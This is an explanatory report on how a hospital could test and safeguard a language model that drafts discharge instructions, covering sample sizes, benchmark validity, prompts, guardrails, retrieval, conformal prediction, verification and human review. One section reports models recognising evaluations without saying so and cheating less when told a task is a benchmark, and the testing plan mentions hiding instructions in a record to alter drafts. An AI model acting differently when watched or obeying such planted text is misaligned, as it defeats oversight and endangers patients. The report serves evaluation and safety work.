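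Proving part of a system correct can reduce the number of tests needed by more than a good reputation can. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) shows that if engineers prove a program correct for all but a fraction w of its inputs, they need only that fraction of the random tests, all drawn from the unproved part. Suppose a conventional program, proved correct, wrote the instructions for the simplest 90% of discharges and the language model wrote the rest. The hospital could then meet its overall limit with about 3,000 error-free drafts from the model, because an error rate of one in 1,000 on a tenth of the patients is one in 10,000 overall.

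### What anyone can show before release

The table assumes independent cases from real use, perfect graders and five minutes of reading per draft.

| Error rate to rule out | Clean drafts needed | Harmful errors a year at that rate | Reading time | Practical before release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 500 | 25 hours | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 50 | 250 hours | Yes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 5 | 2,500 hours | Hard for one hospital, but possible for a provider or a group of hospitals |
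| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | 0.5 | 25,000 hours | Only if software can do most of the checking |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | 0.05 | 250,000 hours | Only for errors that software can recognise with near certainty |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | 0.00005 | 250 million hours | No |

Kaur sets a similar limit. If testers can run at most 100,000 prompts and the suspected harm rate is below about one in 70,000, a clean result can't double the odds that the true rate is half the suspected one. For rarer harms, Kaur recommends looking for other kinds of evidence rather than building larger test sets. More revealing tests would also help. If an attack succeeded against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one failed attempt would provide as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts when the suspected harm rate is one in 1,000. But these figures are illustrative, and testers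 rarely know how often their attacks would succeed against a safe model.

How much testing is practical depends on the kind of error. A program can check the doses in three million drafts against the doctors' orders, but the hospital would need 60 years to collect that many real discharges. Brazil's public clinics could supply the cases within days, but nobody could read three million drafts for missing warnings. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, noted that low-cost computing had made very long tests feasible, and that doubts about the testing equipment and how results are judged then became more important. They also rejected the fixed numerical limits that others had attributed to them, because the strongest supportable claim depends on the system and the available evidence.

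British nuclear guidance, as their 1993 paper describes it, did set a fixed limit. Engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so they had to add separate safety mechanisms if a plant needed a lower failure rate. The hospital wants a rate of one in 10,000 from a language model. If it can read only 3,000 drafts and finds no harmful errors, it can claim a rate below one in 1,000. It must then decide whether to start using a tool that might make 50 harmful errors a year.

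## Do the tests measure what matters in real use?

The hospital could read 3,000 drafts, find no harmful errors and still learn little about rare errors in real use if the test records were tidier than its real ones or the graders checked only the doses. This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. Psychologists developed the idea for qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as personality, and it applies equally to a language model's "safety" or "medical ability".

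Language models now get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams, but these exams can fail to measure how well a model would help a patient. Exam questions state the relevant facts in medical terms and usually list the possible answers. A patient may not know which symptoms matter, may describe them badly, and must then decide what to do with the model's reply.

### What happened when people used the models

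Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured this difference in a randomised trial run from the University of Oxford. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They agreed on the right response to each on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

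Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK imagined themselves in these scenarios, chose a response and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in a control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups gave 600 answers.

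| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right response |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |
| Control group | More often than people using the models (1.76 times the odds) | About as often as people using the models |

Choosing the right response matters more for safety than naming the condition, and accuracy there dropped by about 12 percentage points, compared with 60 for naming conditions. The models alone chose the wrong response in nearly half of cases, so even people who followed their advice perfectly would often have chosen the wrong response.

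In the transcripts, information got lost in both directions. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out facts the model needed. In seven of those 16, the person supplied more symptoms later. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of all conversations, but people often left it out of their final answers. On average, a model suggested 2.21 conditions, about a third of which were correct, and people were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct ones.

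Sometimes the model was at fault. Two people sent very similar messages describing symptoms of bleeding around the brain. One got advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. They gave the models 236 licensing-exam questions about the same medical conditions, and the scores were largely unrelated to how well people did using the models. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of the people using it succeeded. They then replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and their results did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard.

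The participants were not ill, and they earned £2.25 for taking part. Someone with real symptoms might describe them better, or might be too frightened to think clearly. We can't estimate from this trial how often real patients would make mistakes, but it gives us a strong reason not to infer that rate from an exam score.

### How much could a better benchmark fix?

A benchmark is a standard set of test tasks with a scoring rule. In *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) used the Oxford data to estimate how much of the gap better benchmarks could close. They started from the models' 95% success rate when given the full scenarios and made the test more realistic one step at a time.

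The models' success rate fell from 95% to 83% when they received a single message written by a patient instead of a doctor's description. It fell to 64% when patient and model exchanged several messages, and to 34% when the researchers counted the person's final answer instead of the model's. A better benchmark could measure the first two drops, which total 31 points, because they appear in the conversation. Measuring the last drop, of 30 points, requires human participants because it depends on what people do with the model's advice.

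The split is approximate. Raman and colleagues note that the size of each loss depends on the order of the steps, and that other uses could give different numbers. The hospital's tool reads a medical record, so it doesn't depend on patients' incomplete messages, although records can be incomplete too. The last loss still applies, because patients must understand the instructions and follow them at home.

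Doctors reduce the first kind of loss by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which doctors' diagnoses based on the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. When a benchmark supplies the complete history, the model doesn't have to gather it by asking questions.

### Do newer models do better?

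The models in the trial were old by the time it was published in February 2026. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but were unsure whether real users would benefit.

Research on newer models suggests that an artificial test can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 to give health guidance to the public, including advice on how urgently to see a clinician. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reported that the product advised too little urgency in 51.6% of emergencies. In *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) objected that the test had forced the product to answer with a letter from A to D and forbidden it to ask questions.

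A similar test covered five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. In a case of severe asthma, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 25 trials when it could answer in its own words, but in only 4 of 25 when it had to pick a letter. Two Gemini models showed the same pattern, while two Claude models were right every time in both formats. Across 17 scenarios, accuracy rose from 63.6% with the exam format to 70.1% with messages worded as a patient might write them.

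This is good evidence that the format affected the scores, but weaker evidence that the models are safe. Even in the more natural format, the models gave the wrong level of urgency about 30% of the time. Fraile Navarro and colleagues wrote the patients' messages themselves, and two of the five models graded the free-text answers, including their own. The researchers also could not test ChatGPT Health itself, which was unavailable in their region.

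*MedRoundsQA* (2026), by contrast, found that most of the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions came from the answer options. Models and resident physicians then questioned the same simulated patient about 60 difficult cases. The physicians diagnosed 48% correctly and the models 27%, and the physicians needed fewer questions. Simulated patients predicted real people's results poorly in the Oxford trial, so this comparison may not hold with real patients.

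Even a study with real users can make a model look successful if it measures the wrong outcome, such as the users' opinions. Raman and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Abaluck and others of health workers who test patients for conditions such as malaria. When the workers used a model, they rethought their diagnoses and the tests they ordered, and they preferred the notes written with its help. But they became no better at giving tests to the patients who needed them.

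Results have been better for some uses. Ferreira and Rosa (2026), in *Large language models in healthcare*, reviewed 78 studies published up to April 2026 and found that the models mainly helped to speed up documentation, improve text and summarise medical research. They conclude that the evidence supports cautious use for selected tasks under structured oversight. This is encouraging for the hospital, whose tool writes documents and doesn't diagnose patients. But only nine of the 78 studies took place in real clinical care, and six were controlled trials. Faster documentation also doesn't mean fewer harmful errors in the documents.

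### The usual faults of benchmarks

Tests are weak in fields other than medicine too. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed language-model benchmarks on subjects from reasoning to computer programming. They used keywords to narrow 46,114 papers from six leading conferences to 2,189, then used a language model to screen out most of the irrelevant ones. Twenty-nine experts examined the remaining 522 and kept 445. For each benchmark, they recorded how its creators defined the subject, chose the tasks, scored the answers and justified their claims.

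Nearly every paper had a weakness in at least one of these areas. About 22% did not define what they were measuring, and almost half of the definitions in the others were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, and only 53% offered evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

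Reusing exam questions to test a model can introduce a hidden bias. An exam that bans calculators uses numbers chosen to be easy to work with by hand, so a model's score on it may not predict how the model handles awkward numbers.

The percentages are approximate. When two reviewers independently read the same 46 papers, they agreed only moderately (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review also left out benchmarks that companies had released without peer review and benchmarks published in specialist medical journals.

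Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to people who build benchmarks:

1. Define what the benchmark measures.
2. Keep unrelated skills, such as following a strict answer format, from affecting the score.
3. Choose tasks that represent the full range of the subject.
4. Explain the limits of any reused data.
5. Check whether the model saw the questions during training.
6. Report statistical uncertainty.
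7. Study the errors as well as counting them.
8. Justify the claim that the benchmark measures what it should.

Following the second recommendation would have revealed the problem with the lettered answers in the asthma case. The fifth matters because a model may have memorised published questions but can't have memorised the record of a patient admitted last week.

### What healthcare studies leave out

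A benchmark can measure accuracy well and still miss other things that guidelines require. *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Matsuoka, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) sorted 247 studies by the subjects in Japan's AI Guidelines for Business and a related guide to AI safety evaluation. Of these, 143 (57.9%) measured accuracy, 17 (6.9%) measured robustness, two (0.8%) measured privacy protection and none measured security.

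They caution that these figures reflect gaps in reporting and do not show that the models performed poorly. A company may have tested its product's security without publishing the results, or security specialists may have published their own results elsewhere. The search ended on 15 January 2025, so the review does not cover later studies that may have filled the gaps.

The review has a construct validity problem of its own. It sorted studies by keywords, and the keywords for "fairness and inclusiveness" included "concise" and "comprehensive". A study that measured whether answers were concise could therefore count as a study of fairness, so the figure of 37.7% for that subject is probably too high. A language model helped with the sorting, and an automated check found it 98.9% consistent, but a consistent method can still put studies in the wrong category.

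The near absence of privacy and security tests is harder to attribute to a sorting error. The hospital should not assume that a published evaluation of a similar tool tested whether one patient's details could appear in another's instructions.

### Models that recognise a test

Test results also apply to real use only if a model behaves the same way in both. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. Given one transcript of each kind, the models rated the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among the models from each company, the newest did best. Models may also recognize a test without disclosing it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites testing by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations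 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

A model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave differently in it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, found that recognition and changes in behaviour can diverge substantially. But some models do change. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment, which its author calls very tentative, using a task that tempted models to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark. The previous version's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%.

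Such a model could look safer in testing than it would be in use. Monitoring it after release would help, but that may be getting harder too. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The institute is mainly concerned with agents that carry out long tasks by themselves. A tool that drafts discharge instructions has fewer opportunities to cheat, but the hospital should still avoid giving it obvious signs that it is being tested, such as invented patient names or exam-style questions.

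### A valid test of the hospital's tool

Raman and colleagues recommend testing in stages, starting with existing benchmarks and then checking each assumption that makes the benchmark differ from real use. The hospital could adapt this approach.

| Stage | What the hospital does | What it learns |
|---|---|---|
| Define | Writes down what counts as a harmful error, with examples of wrong doses, missing drugs and missing warnings | Whether graders agree on what they are counting |
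| Screen | Runs the finished product on difficult past records, including incomplete ones and patients who take many drugs | Whether the tool has obvious faults |
| Attack | Checks for other patients' details in the drafts, and tries to change a draft by hiding instructions in a record | Whether the tool has privacy and security faults that an accuracy score would miss |
| Shadow | Has the tool draft instructions for every new discharge, while patients receive only the doctor's version | How often the drafts contain harmful errors in ordinary use |
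| Patients | Randomly gives patients either checked drafts or doctors' instructions, and sees whether they can follow them | Whether the drafts help people take their medicines correctly |

In the shadow stage, the hospital should include every discharge, because staff who chose the cases might leave out the confusing ones. Clinicians should grade the drafts without knowing how the tool's provider expects it to perform. This stage also avoids much of the problem of models recognising tests, because a model cannot tell a shadow draft from a real one if the software sends it exactly what it would send in normal use.

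The patient stage should measure what people do, because patients often say they understand instructions when they don't. A nurse could ask them to sort a week's pills into a box and explain which old prescriptions they will stop. The group should include people with poor eyesight, people who read little English and relatives who manage someone else's medicines. A pharmacist would correct any mistakes before the patient went home.

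This stage would need far fewer patients than the shadow stage needs drafts, because misunderstandings are probably much more common than the errors the hospital is trying to rule out. If only 2% of patients misread a flawless draft, 1,000 people a year would misunderstand their instructions, while the hospital's limit allows five harmful drafts. Patients misread doctors' instructions too, so the hospital needs the comparison group to find out whether the tool makes misreading more or less common.

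## Can technical safeguards keep a model within its limits?

Testing shows the hospital how often its tool makes harmful errors but doesn't prevent them. To do that, a provider can tell the model what not to do, screen its text, give it reliable documents to work from, hold back answers that are too uncertain, or prove a property of one part of the system. These safeguards support stronger claims in roughly that order, but the strongest claims cover very little of what the system does.

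### Instructions

Providers usually set a model's limits in a system prompt, which is text the model receives before the user's message. The prompt shifts the model's token probabilities, which makes forbidden answers less likely but does not block them.

In *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024) tested whether a prompt could keep two models within the FDA's criteria for software that isn't a medical device. They told GPT-4 and Llama 3 to support doctors' judgement without directing it, and specifically warned them not to give directives in time-critical emergencies. They then asked for help with five emergencies, including a cardiac arrest and a severe allergic reaction, and ran each request five times. All 25 of GPT-4's answers broke the rule, as did 13 of Llama 3's (52%). When the user said "I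 am just an intern and I don't know what to do", 80% of GPT-4's answers and 36% of Llama 3's broke it.

On requests about preventive care, every final answer complied. But Llama 3 sometimes displayed a forbidden recommendation before quickly replacing it with a refusal, and a doctor might have read it by then.

The researchers judged all the advice clinically appropriate, so breaking the rule did not necessarily endanger the patient. A model that followed the rule might have refused to name the drug that stops a severe allergic reaction. But the researchers' table lists aspirin as Llama 3's recommendation for the allergic reaction, the stroke and the opioid overdose. Aspirin treats neither an allergic reaction nor an overdose, and it can make a stroke worse if the cause is bleeding.

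The journal version, *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (2025), reached the same conclusion. Weissman told Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, that the models kept giving such advice even when the prompt included one or more examples of acceptable answers.

Both models are now several generations old. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on the simpler limit of staying on topic. Its system prompts defined 21 roles, such as a bank's assistant and a medical scheduler, and listed what each could and couldn't discuss. The test used permitted questions, unrelated exam questions, and those exam questions reworded to look relevant to the role.

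| Model | Permitted questions accepted | Off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |

This is much better than GPT-4's record in emergencies, although refusing an off-topic exam question is also easier than refusing to help a dying patient. Even so, GPT-5 answered about one in 60 plain off-topic questions, and Claude Opus 4.1 about one in 20. Smaller models could be far worse. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused only 7.9% of these questions, so a provider that switched to a cheaper model might lose a limit it thought it had set.

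Adding a reminder of the rules after each question helped some models but made others worse. With one such reminder, Llama 3.3 refused 98.4% of plain off-topic questions, up from 69.7%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's refusal rate rose to 100%, but the share of permitted questions it accepted fell from 96.7% to 56.6%.

Recognising a rule is easier for a model than following it. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) had models continue medical conversations in which a published clinical guideline applied. The best model, GPT-5, followed the guideline 63.2% of the time, but even the worst model recognised guideline recommendations in a conversation 71.1% of the time.

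A system prompt alone cannot guarantee that a model will follow its instructions, but ordinary software can easily enforce some of them. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a bedside system whose prompt tells the model to write three sentences, include a fixed label saying that a physician must review the text, and never state a diagnosis. A short program can count the sentences, look for the label, and reject any output that fails either check. The third rule is harder to check this way, because a sentence like "the picture fits early sepsis" states a diagnosis without using the word "diagnosis".

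### Guardrails

A guardrail is software around a model that screens or blocks its inputs or outputs. Many guardrails are themselves language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. This makes them flexible, but they make mistakes.

*Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested four widely available guardrails on inputs and outputs from question-answering systems at Bloomberg, a financial company. The inputs came from people deliberately trying to provoke unsafe answers, for example by seeking confidential information or personal investment advice. Annotators judged 5,898 inputs and 772 outputs unsafe. In their standard configuration, the guardrails caught 7% to 22% of the unsafe inputs and 1% to 12% of the unsafe outputs. Almost none flagged "Should I buy SPY today?", a request for advice on a stock market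 fund.

The guardrails missed financial misconduct, which is unsurprising because their developers had built them to catch content such as violence and hate speech. The researchers therefore added the financial categories to the guardrails' instructions. Google's ShieldGemma then did best, catching 35% of unsafe inputs and 25% of unsafe outputs. But it also flagged 32.8% of 649 ordinary business questions, which is too many for a bank to use it.

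Guardrails trained for a particular field should do better there than general ones. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for ways to hide "haircuts" in asset valuations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's assumed value to allow for risk, so the request is about deceiving people, but a general guardrail may not flag it. The paper's guardrail, trained on financial, medical and legal examples, outperformed a leading general one by up to 8.9% on prompts and 15.3% on responses. However, GPT-4o wrote the specialist prompts from Wikipedia material, so real users' requests may be harder to classify.

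Some newer results look very good. The guardrail in *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) missed 6 of 369 violations and wrongly blocked 1 of 238 harmless items, a false alarm rate of 0.42%. At 0.42%, the hospital would get about 210 false alarms a year, while a tool that met its limit would produce at most five harmful drafts. The true false alarm rate could be as high as 2%, because the test included so few harmless items.

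A more basic problem is that such a filter would miss a wrong dose of a blood thinner, because the draft would contain nothing offensive or suspicious. A filter on the inputs wouldn't help either, since a patient's record contains nothing improper. The most useful guardrail would be the conventional program that compares each dose with the doctor's order.

Screening inputs can make a medical chatbot's replies worse. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) reports that guardrails blocked some dangerous questions before the model could explain why they were dangerous, so the user got a less helpful refusal. It recommends using ShieldGemma as an additional filter but not as the main defence; ShieldGemma wrongly blocked only 0.1% of harmless questions. Gehrmann and colleagues also recommend several layers of protection, which help most when they fail on different inputs.

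A measured catch rate describes how a guardrail performed on one collection of text. Turning that rate into a guarantee requires a statistical bound, and the guarantee then holds only for inputs drawn from the same source as that text.

### Retrieval

With retrieval, a system searches a database for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, and the model uses them to write its answer. This gives the model facts it may never have learned and gives the reader a source to check.

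Legal publishers once marketed retrieval as a way to eliminate hallucination. LexisNexis, for example, promised "hallucination-free" legal citations, according to the preprint of *Hallucination-Free?* (2024). In that study, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested such claims with more than 200 legal questions, which they had registered in advance, according to Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial*. The publishers' tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers. GPT-4 on its own hallucinated in 43%, according to the chart in LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026).

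So retrieval helped, but it didn't do what the advertising claimed. The search can return the wrong case, or the model can misstate the right one. Similarly, a tool at the hospital could retrieve the correct leaflet for a drug, describe the drug accurately, and still tell a patient to take it after the doctor had stopped it.

The 17% and 33% figures, which people still cite, are probably too high for today's products. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* calls the study "old and outdated" and argues that current tools are far more accurate. These tools still make errors, though. beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) describes an April 2026 decision in which a US appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared, apparently after August 2025, with Westlaw's CoCounsel.

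We can't use one brief or a count of court cases about AI errors to estimate how often CoCounsel gets things wrong. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports 1,058 such cases in the United States by June 2026, but that count covers every kind of AI tool, and about 60% of the cases involved people without a lawyer. Nobody knows how many filings contained errors that no one noticed. A law firm that wants a current error rate has to measure it.

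### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that attaches a guarantee to a model's answers without assuming that the model is accurate. It is simplest to use when there are only a few possible answers. Suppose the hospital uses its model to determine from a doctor's note how often a patient should take a drug, such as once a day, twice a day or once a week. The hospital will accept a 5% error rate for this step.

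1. It chooses a score that measures how badly an answer fits a case, such as 1 minus the probability the model gives that answer.
2. It collects 999 past cases for which pharmacists have established the correct answer, and calculates the score of the correct answer in each. These are the calibration cases.
3. It sorts the 999 scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (999 + 1) × (1 − 0.05) = 950. Suppose this score is 0.82.
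4. For each new patient, it keeps every answer that scores 0.82 or less.

If "once a day" scores 0.30, "twice a day" scores 0.75 and everything else scores above 0.82, the method returns the first two answers and a person has to choose between them. If it returns only one answer, the tool can use it.

The method guarantees at least a 95% chance that the remaining answers include the correct one. If the new case comes from the same source as the other 999, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. In 950 of those places, the score is no higher than the threshold, so the method keeps the correct answer. The guarantee holds even with a poor model, but people then have longer lists of answers to sort out.

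However, the guarantee is only an average over all patients. Suppose 5% of the hospital's patients have severe kidney disease, which often changes how they should take a drug. If the method fails for 3% of the other patients, it can fail for 43% of those with kidney disease and still have an overall failure rate of 5%:

0.95 × 3% + 0.05 × 43% = 5%

In the most extreme case, it could fail every patient with kidney disease and nobody else.

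The error rate can also be higher than average in the cases where the tool acts alone. Suppose the method returns a single answer for 60% of patients and several answers for the rest. All the failures could be among the single answers, and then 8.3% of those would be wrong. The hospital would be most inclined to use these answers without checking them.

The hospital can calibrate separately for each group of patients, and the guarantee then holds within each group. But it needs at least 19 calibration cases per group for a 5% error rate, and many more for the lists to be short enough to be useful. For an error rate of one in 10,000, it needs at least 9,999 per group. The actual failure rate also depends on which cases the hospital happens to collect. If many hospitals each calibrated on 999 cases, their failure rates would average 5%, but would typically range from about 3.7% to 6.4%.

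*Available Guardrails* measures how many fewer cases systems can decide under stricter targets when they are allowed to abstain. One system that screened an AI agent's use of software tools could decide 79% of cases with a safety target of 80%, but only 17% with a target of 90%. A recommendation system with a 90% target could decide 4% of cases once the researchers required the target to hold in small groups.

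A whole discharge draft is harder to handle, because nobody can list all the possible drafts. The hospital could instead score how suspicious each draft looks and send the most suspicious ones to a doctor. To guarantee that this caught 95% of harmful drafts on average, the hospital would need at least 19 known harmful drafts for calibration. A tool that only just met the hospital's limit would take nearly four years to produce that many.

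All of this assumes that future cases resemble past ones. A new drug, a new group of patients or a new model can shift the scores while the threshold stays the same. Guardrails with a fixed threshold have the same weakness. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studies how they behave after a provider updates the underlying model. It counts a guardrail as damaged if its false alarms at least double, so it blocks too much, or fall by at least half, so it may let too much through. The hospital would have to recalibrate after each update, using answers that pharmacists have established as correct.

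### Formal verification

Formal verification can prove that a property holds in every case within a defined range, including untested cases. The proof still holds if future patients differ from past ones, as long as their cases stay within that range. But no one can yet describe more than a small part of a language system precisely enough to verify.

A yearly competition for programs that verify neural networks includes one set of language problems, safeNLP, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The problems concern two small networks that classify sentences. One recognises questions such as "Are you a robot?", because EU law requires chatbots to disclose that they are machines. The other classifies medical queries.

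To create a problem, the researchers produce variations of a sentence with typing errors, changed words and different phrasing. Software converts each variation into an embedding, here a list of 30 numbers that gives its position in a 30-dimensional space, where sentences with similar meanings should be close together. The researchers then draw the smallest box that contains all the variations, and the verifier must prove that the network gives the right label to every point in it.

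The box contains infinitely many points, so the verifier works with ranges. Suppose one unit in the network multiplies an input by 3, subtracts 1 and replaces any negative result with zero. If the input is between 0.2 and 0.4, the output must be between 0 and 0.2. The verifier carries such ranges through the whole network. If the lowest possible score for the right label is above the highest possible score for the wrong one, the proof is complete. If the ranges overlap, the verifier can split the box into smaller ones and try again.

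The 2026 benchmark contained 1,080 of these problems, with 20 seconds allowed for each. The networks have one hidden layer of 128 units and about 4,200 parameters, while large language models have billions. A successful proof shows that one small filter gives the same label to every point in one box. If the filter sits in front of a chatbot, the proof shows that the filter will recognise certain questions, but not that the chatbot's answers are true.

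Even the claim about questions is weaker than it sounds, because almost every point in a box corresponds to no sentence. A verifier can therefore prove a great deal about a region that contains hardly any real questions. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, call this problem the "embedding gap". Smaller boxes are easier to verify but contain fewer of the sentences people might type.

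A box can also contain the wrong sentences. In one example, a user says they like to chat to a human and asks "are you one?" A language model asked to rephrase this produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is no longer a question about whether the chatbot is human. If that sentence falls inside the box, a verified filter is certain to mislabel it.

Size is therefore only part of the obstacle. The competition also included an image network with 138 million parameters, but every point in a box of inputs to that network is still an image.

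Verifiers can have bugs too. In the main part of the competition, eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one incorrect result or failed to back up a claimed counterexample, although the winner made only one such error. The organisers hope to eventually require proofs that other software can check.

### Must a language model hallucinate?

Some hallucination may be unavoidable, but two theorems that seem to support this both depend on assumptions that a product doesn't have to satisfy.

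The first is by Kalai and colleagues, who linked a model's errors in writing statements to its errors in judging them. Their full inequality has two further terms:

rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × (rate of misjudged statements) − (valid answers ÷ wrong answers) − δ

The rate of misjudged statements comes from a test in which half the statements are valid and half are errors picked at random. The fraction compares the number of valid answers to a question with the number of wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, or how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in its training text. The theorem also assumes that the training text contains no errors.

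A question about someone's birthday has one valid answer and 364 wrong ones. If a perfectly calibrated model misjudges 10% of statements in the test, it must generate errors at least 2 × 10% − 1/364 ≈ 19.7% of the time. But if its calibration error, δ, is 20%, this lower bound falls below zero and the theorem no longer rules out any error rate. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, but post-training can make it large, for instance by teaching the model to say "I don't know" far more often than people do in the training text.

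Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli published the second theorem in 2024, using an argument from the theory of computation. They number every possible language model and a list of questions, then define a "truth" that differs from the first model's answer to the first question, the second model's answer to the second question, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong about something. A more elaborate version makes every model wrong infinitely often.

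This proof is valid, but the hospital can conclude little from it. The "truth" in the proof is whatever makes the models fail, and it need not resemble medicine. The theorem also sets no minimum error rate. A model could be wrong infinitely often over an endless series of questions and still make fewer than one error per billion answers. The proof also treats "I don't know" as a wrong answer.

A product can decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system with a calculator and a fixed database of questions and answers would never hallucinate if it replied "I don't know" to everything else. The theorems on hallucination do rule out a model that answers every question correctly.

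Kalai and colleagues therefore want test instructions to include how confident a model should be before it answers. If the required confidence is t, a correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t) points. When t is 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model that is 80% sure would lose one point on average by answering, so it should abstain. A model that is 95% sure would gain half a point on average, so it should answer.

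At the hospital's limit of one harmful error in 10,000 drafts, t would be 99.99% and the penalty for a mistake would be 9,999 points. The rule works only if the model's confidence scores reliably distinguish 99.99% from 99.9%, and checking that would take tens of thousands of graded drafts. A cautious tool would also leave more work for doctors. If it declined to draft instructions for one discharge in ten, they would have to write 5,000 sets a year themselves, and they would still have to decide how carefully to read the other 45,000.

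## Does human review make the output safe?

Someone still has to approve the tool's drafts, and many guidelines rely on that person to keep patients safe. The FDA exempts some software if a doctor can review the basis for its recommendations, the EU's AI Act requires a design that people can oversee, and Ontario's minister defended the province's AI scribes by pointing out that doctors make the final decisions. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) quotes the World Health Organization as saying that "the final decision should remain with humans".

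Atiku (2026), in *Regulating the drafting fiction*, analysed 74 official documents relevant to AI scribes. Thirteen deal with scribes directly, and their central safeguard is the clinician's check. Few of them say how long a careful check should take. Manitoba's medical regulator tells doctors to "verify and validate" AI-generated text, but doesn't say whether to compare it with the recording, the transcript or their own memory. Under what Atiku calls the "drafting fiction", the text counts as a mere draft until a clinician's signature turns it into a medical record.

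### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer can catch errors only with enough time, enough knowledge, access to the source records and the authority to refuse a draft.

Clinicians in simulations took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note, according to *For the record*, a review of research on scribes. At that pace, editing the hospital's 50,000 drafts would take 3,750 hours a year, more than two full-time clinicians work. Hospitals buy these tools to save time, so they may be reluctant to use that time for checking. Wang and Wang describe a project in which the median time to complete a rehabilitation discharge summary fell from 23 minutes to 10. Nine of the 11 summaries sampled for safety contained an error that a therapist had to check.

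Clinicians in a survey reported an average verification rate of 70%, which *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* interprets to mean that nearly a third of AI-drafted content gets no line-by-line review. Some of them may sensibly have concentrated on the riskiest passages, but the survey results aren't enough to tell this apart from carelessness.

Reviewers can recognize an error only if they know enough about the subject. *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* (Dreher, Sauer and colleagues, 2026) is based on interviews with 17 German trainees in general practice, one of whom said "I have to have a certain amount of knowledge" to notice an error. The doctor who left the nonexistent splint in an emergency discharge note was also the least experienced of the six.

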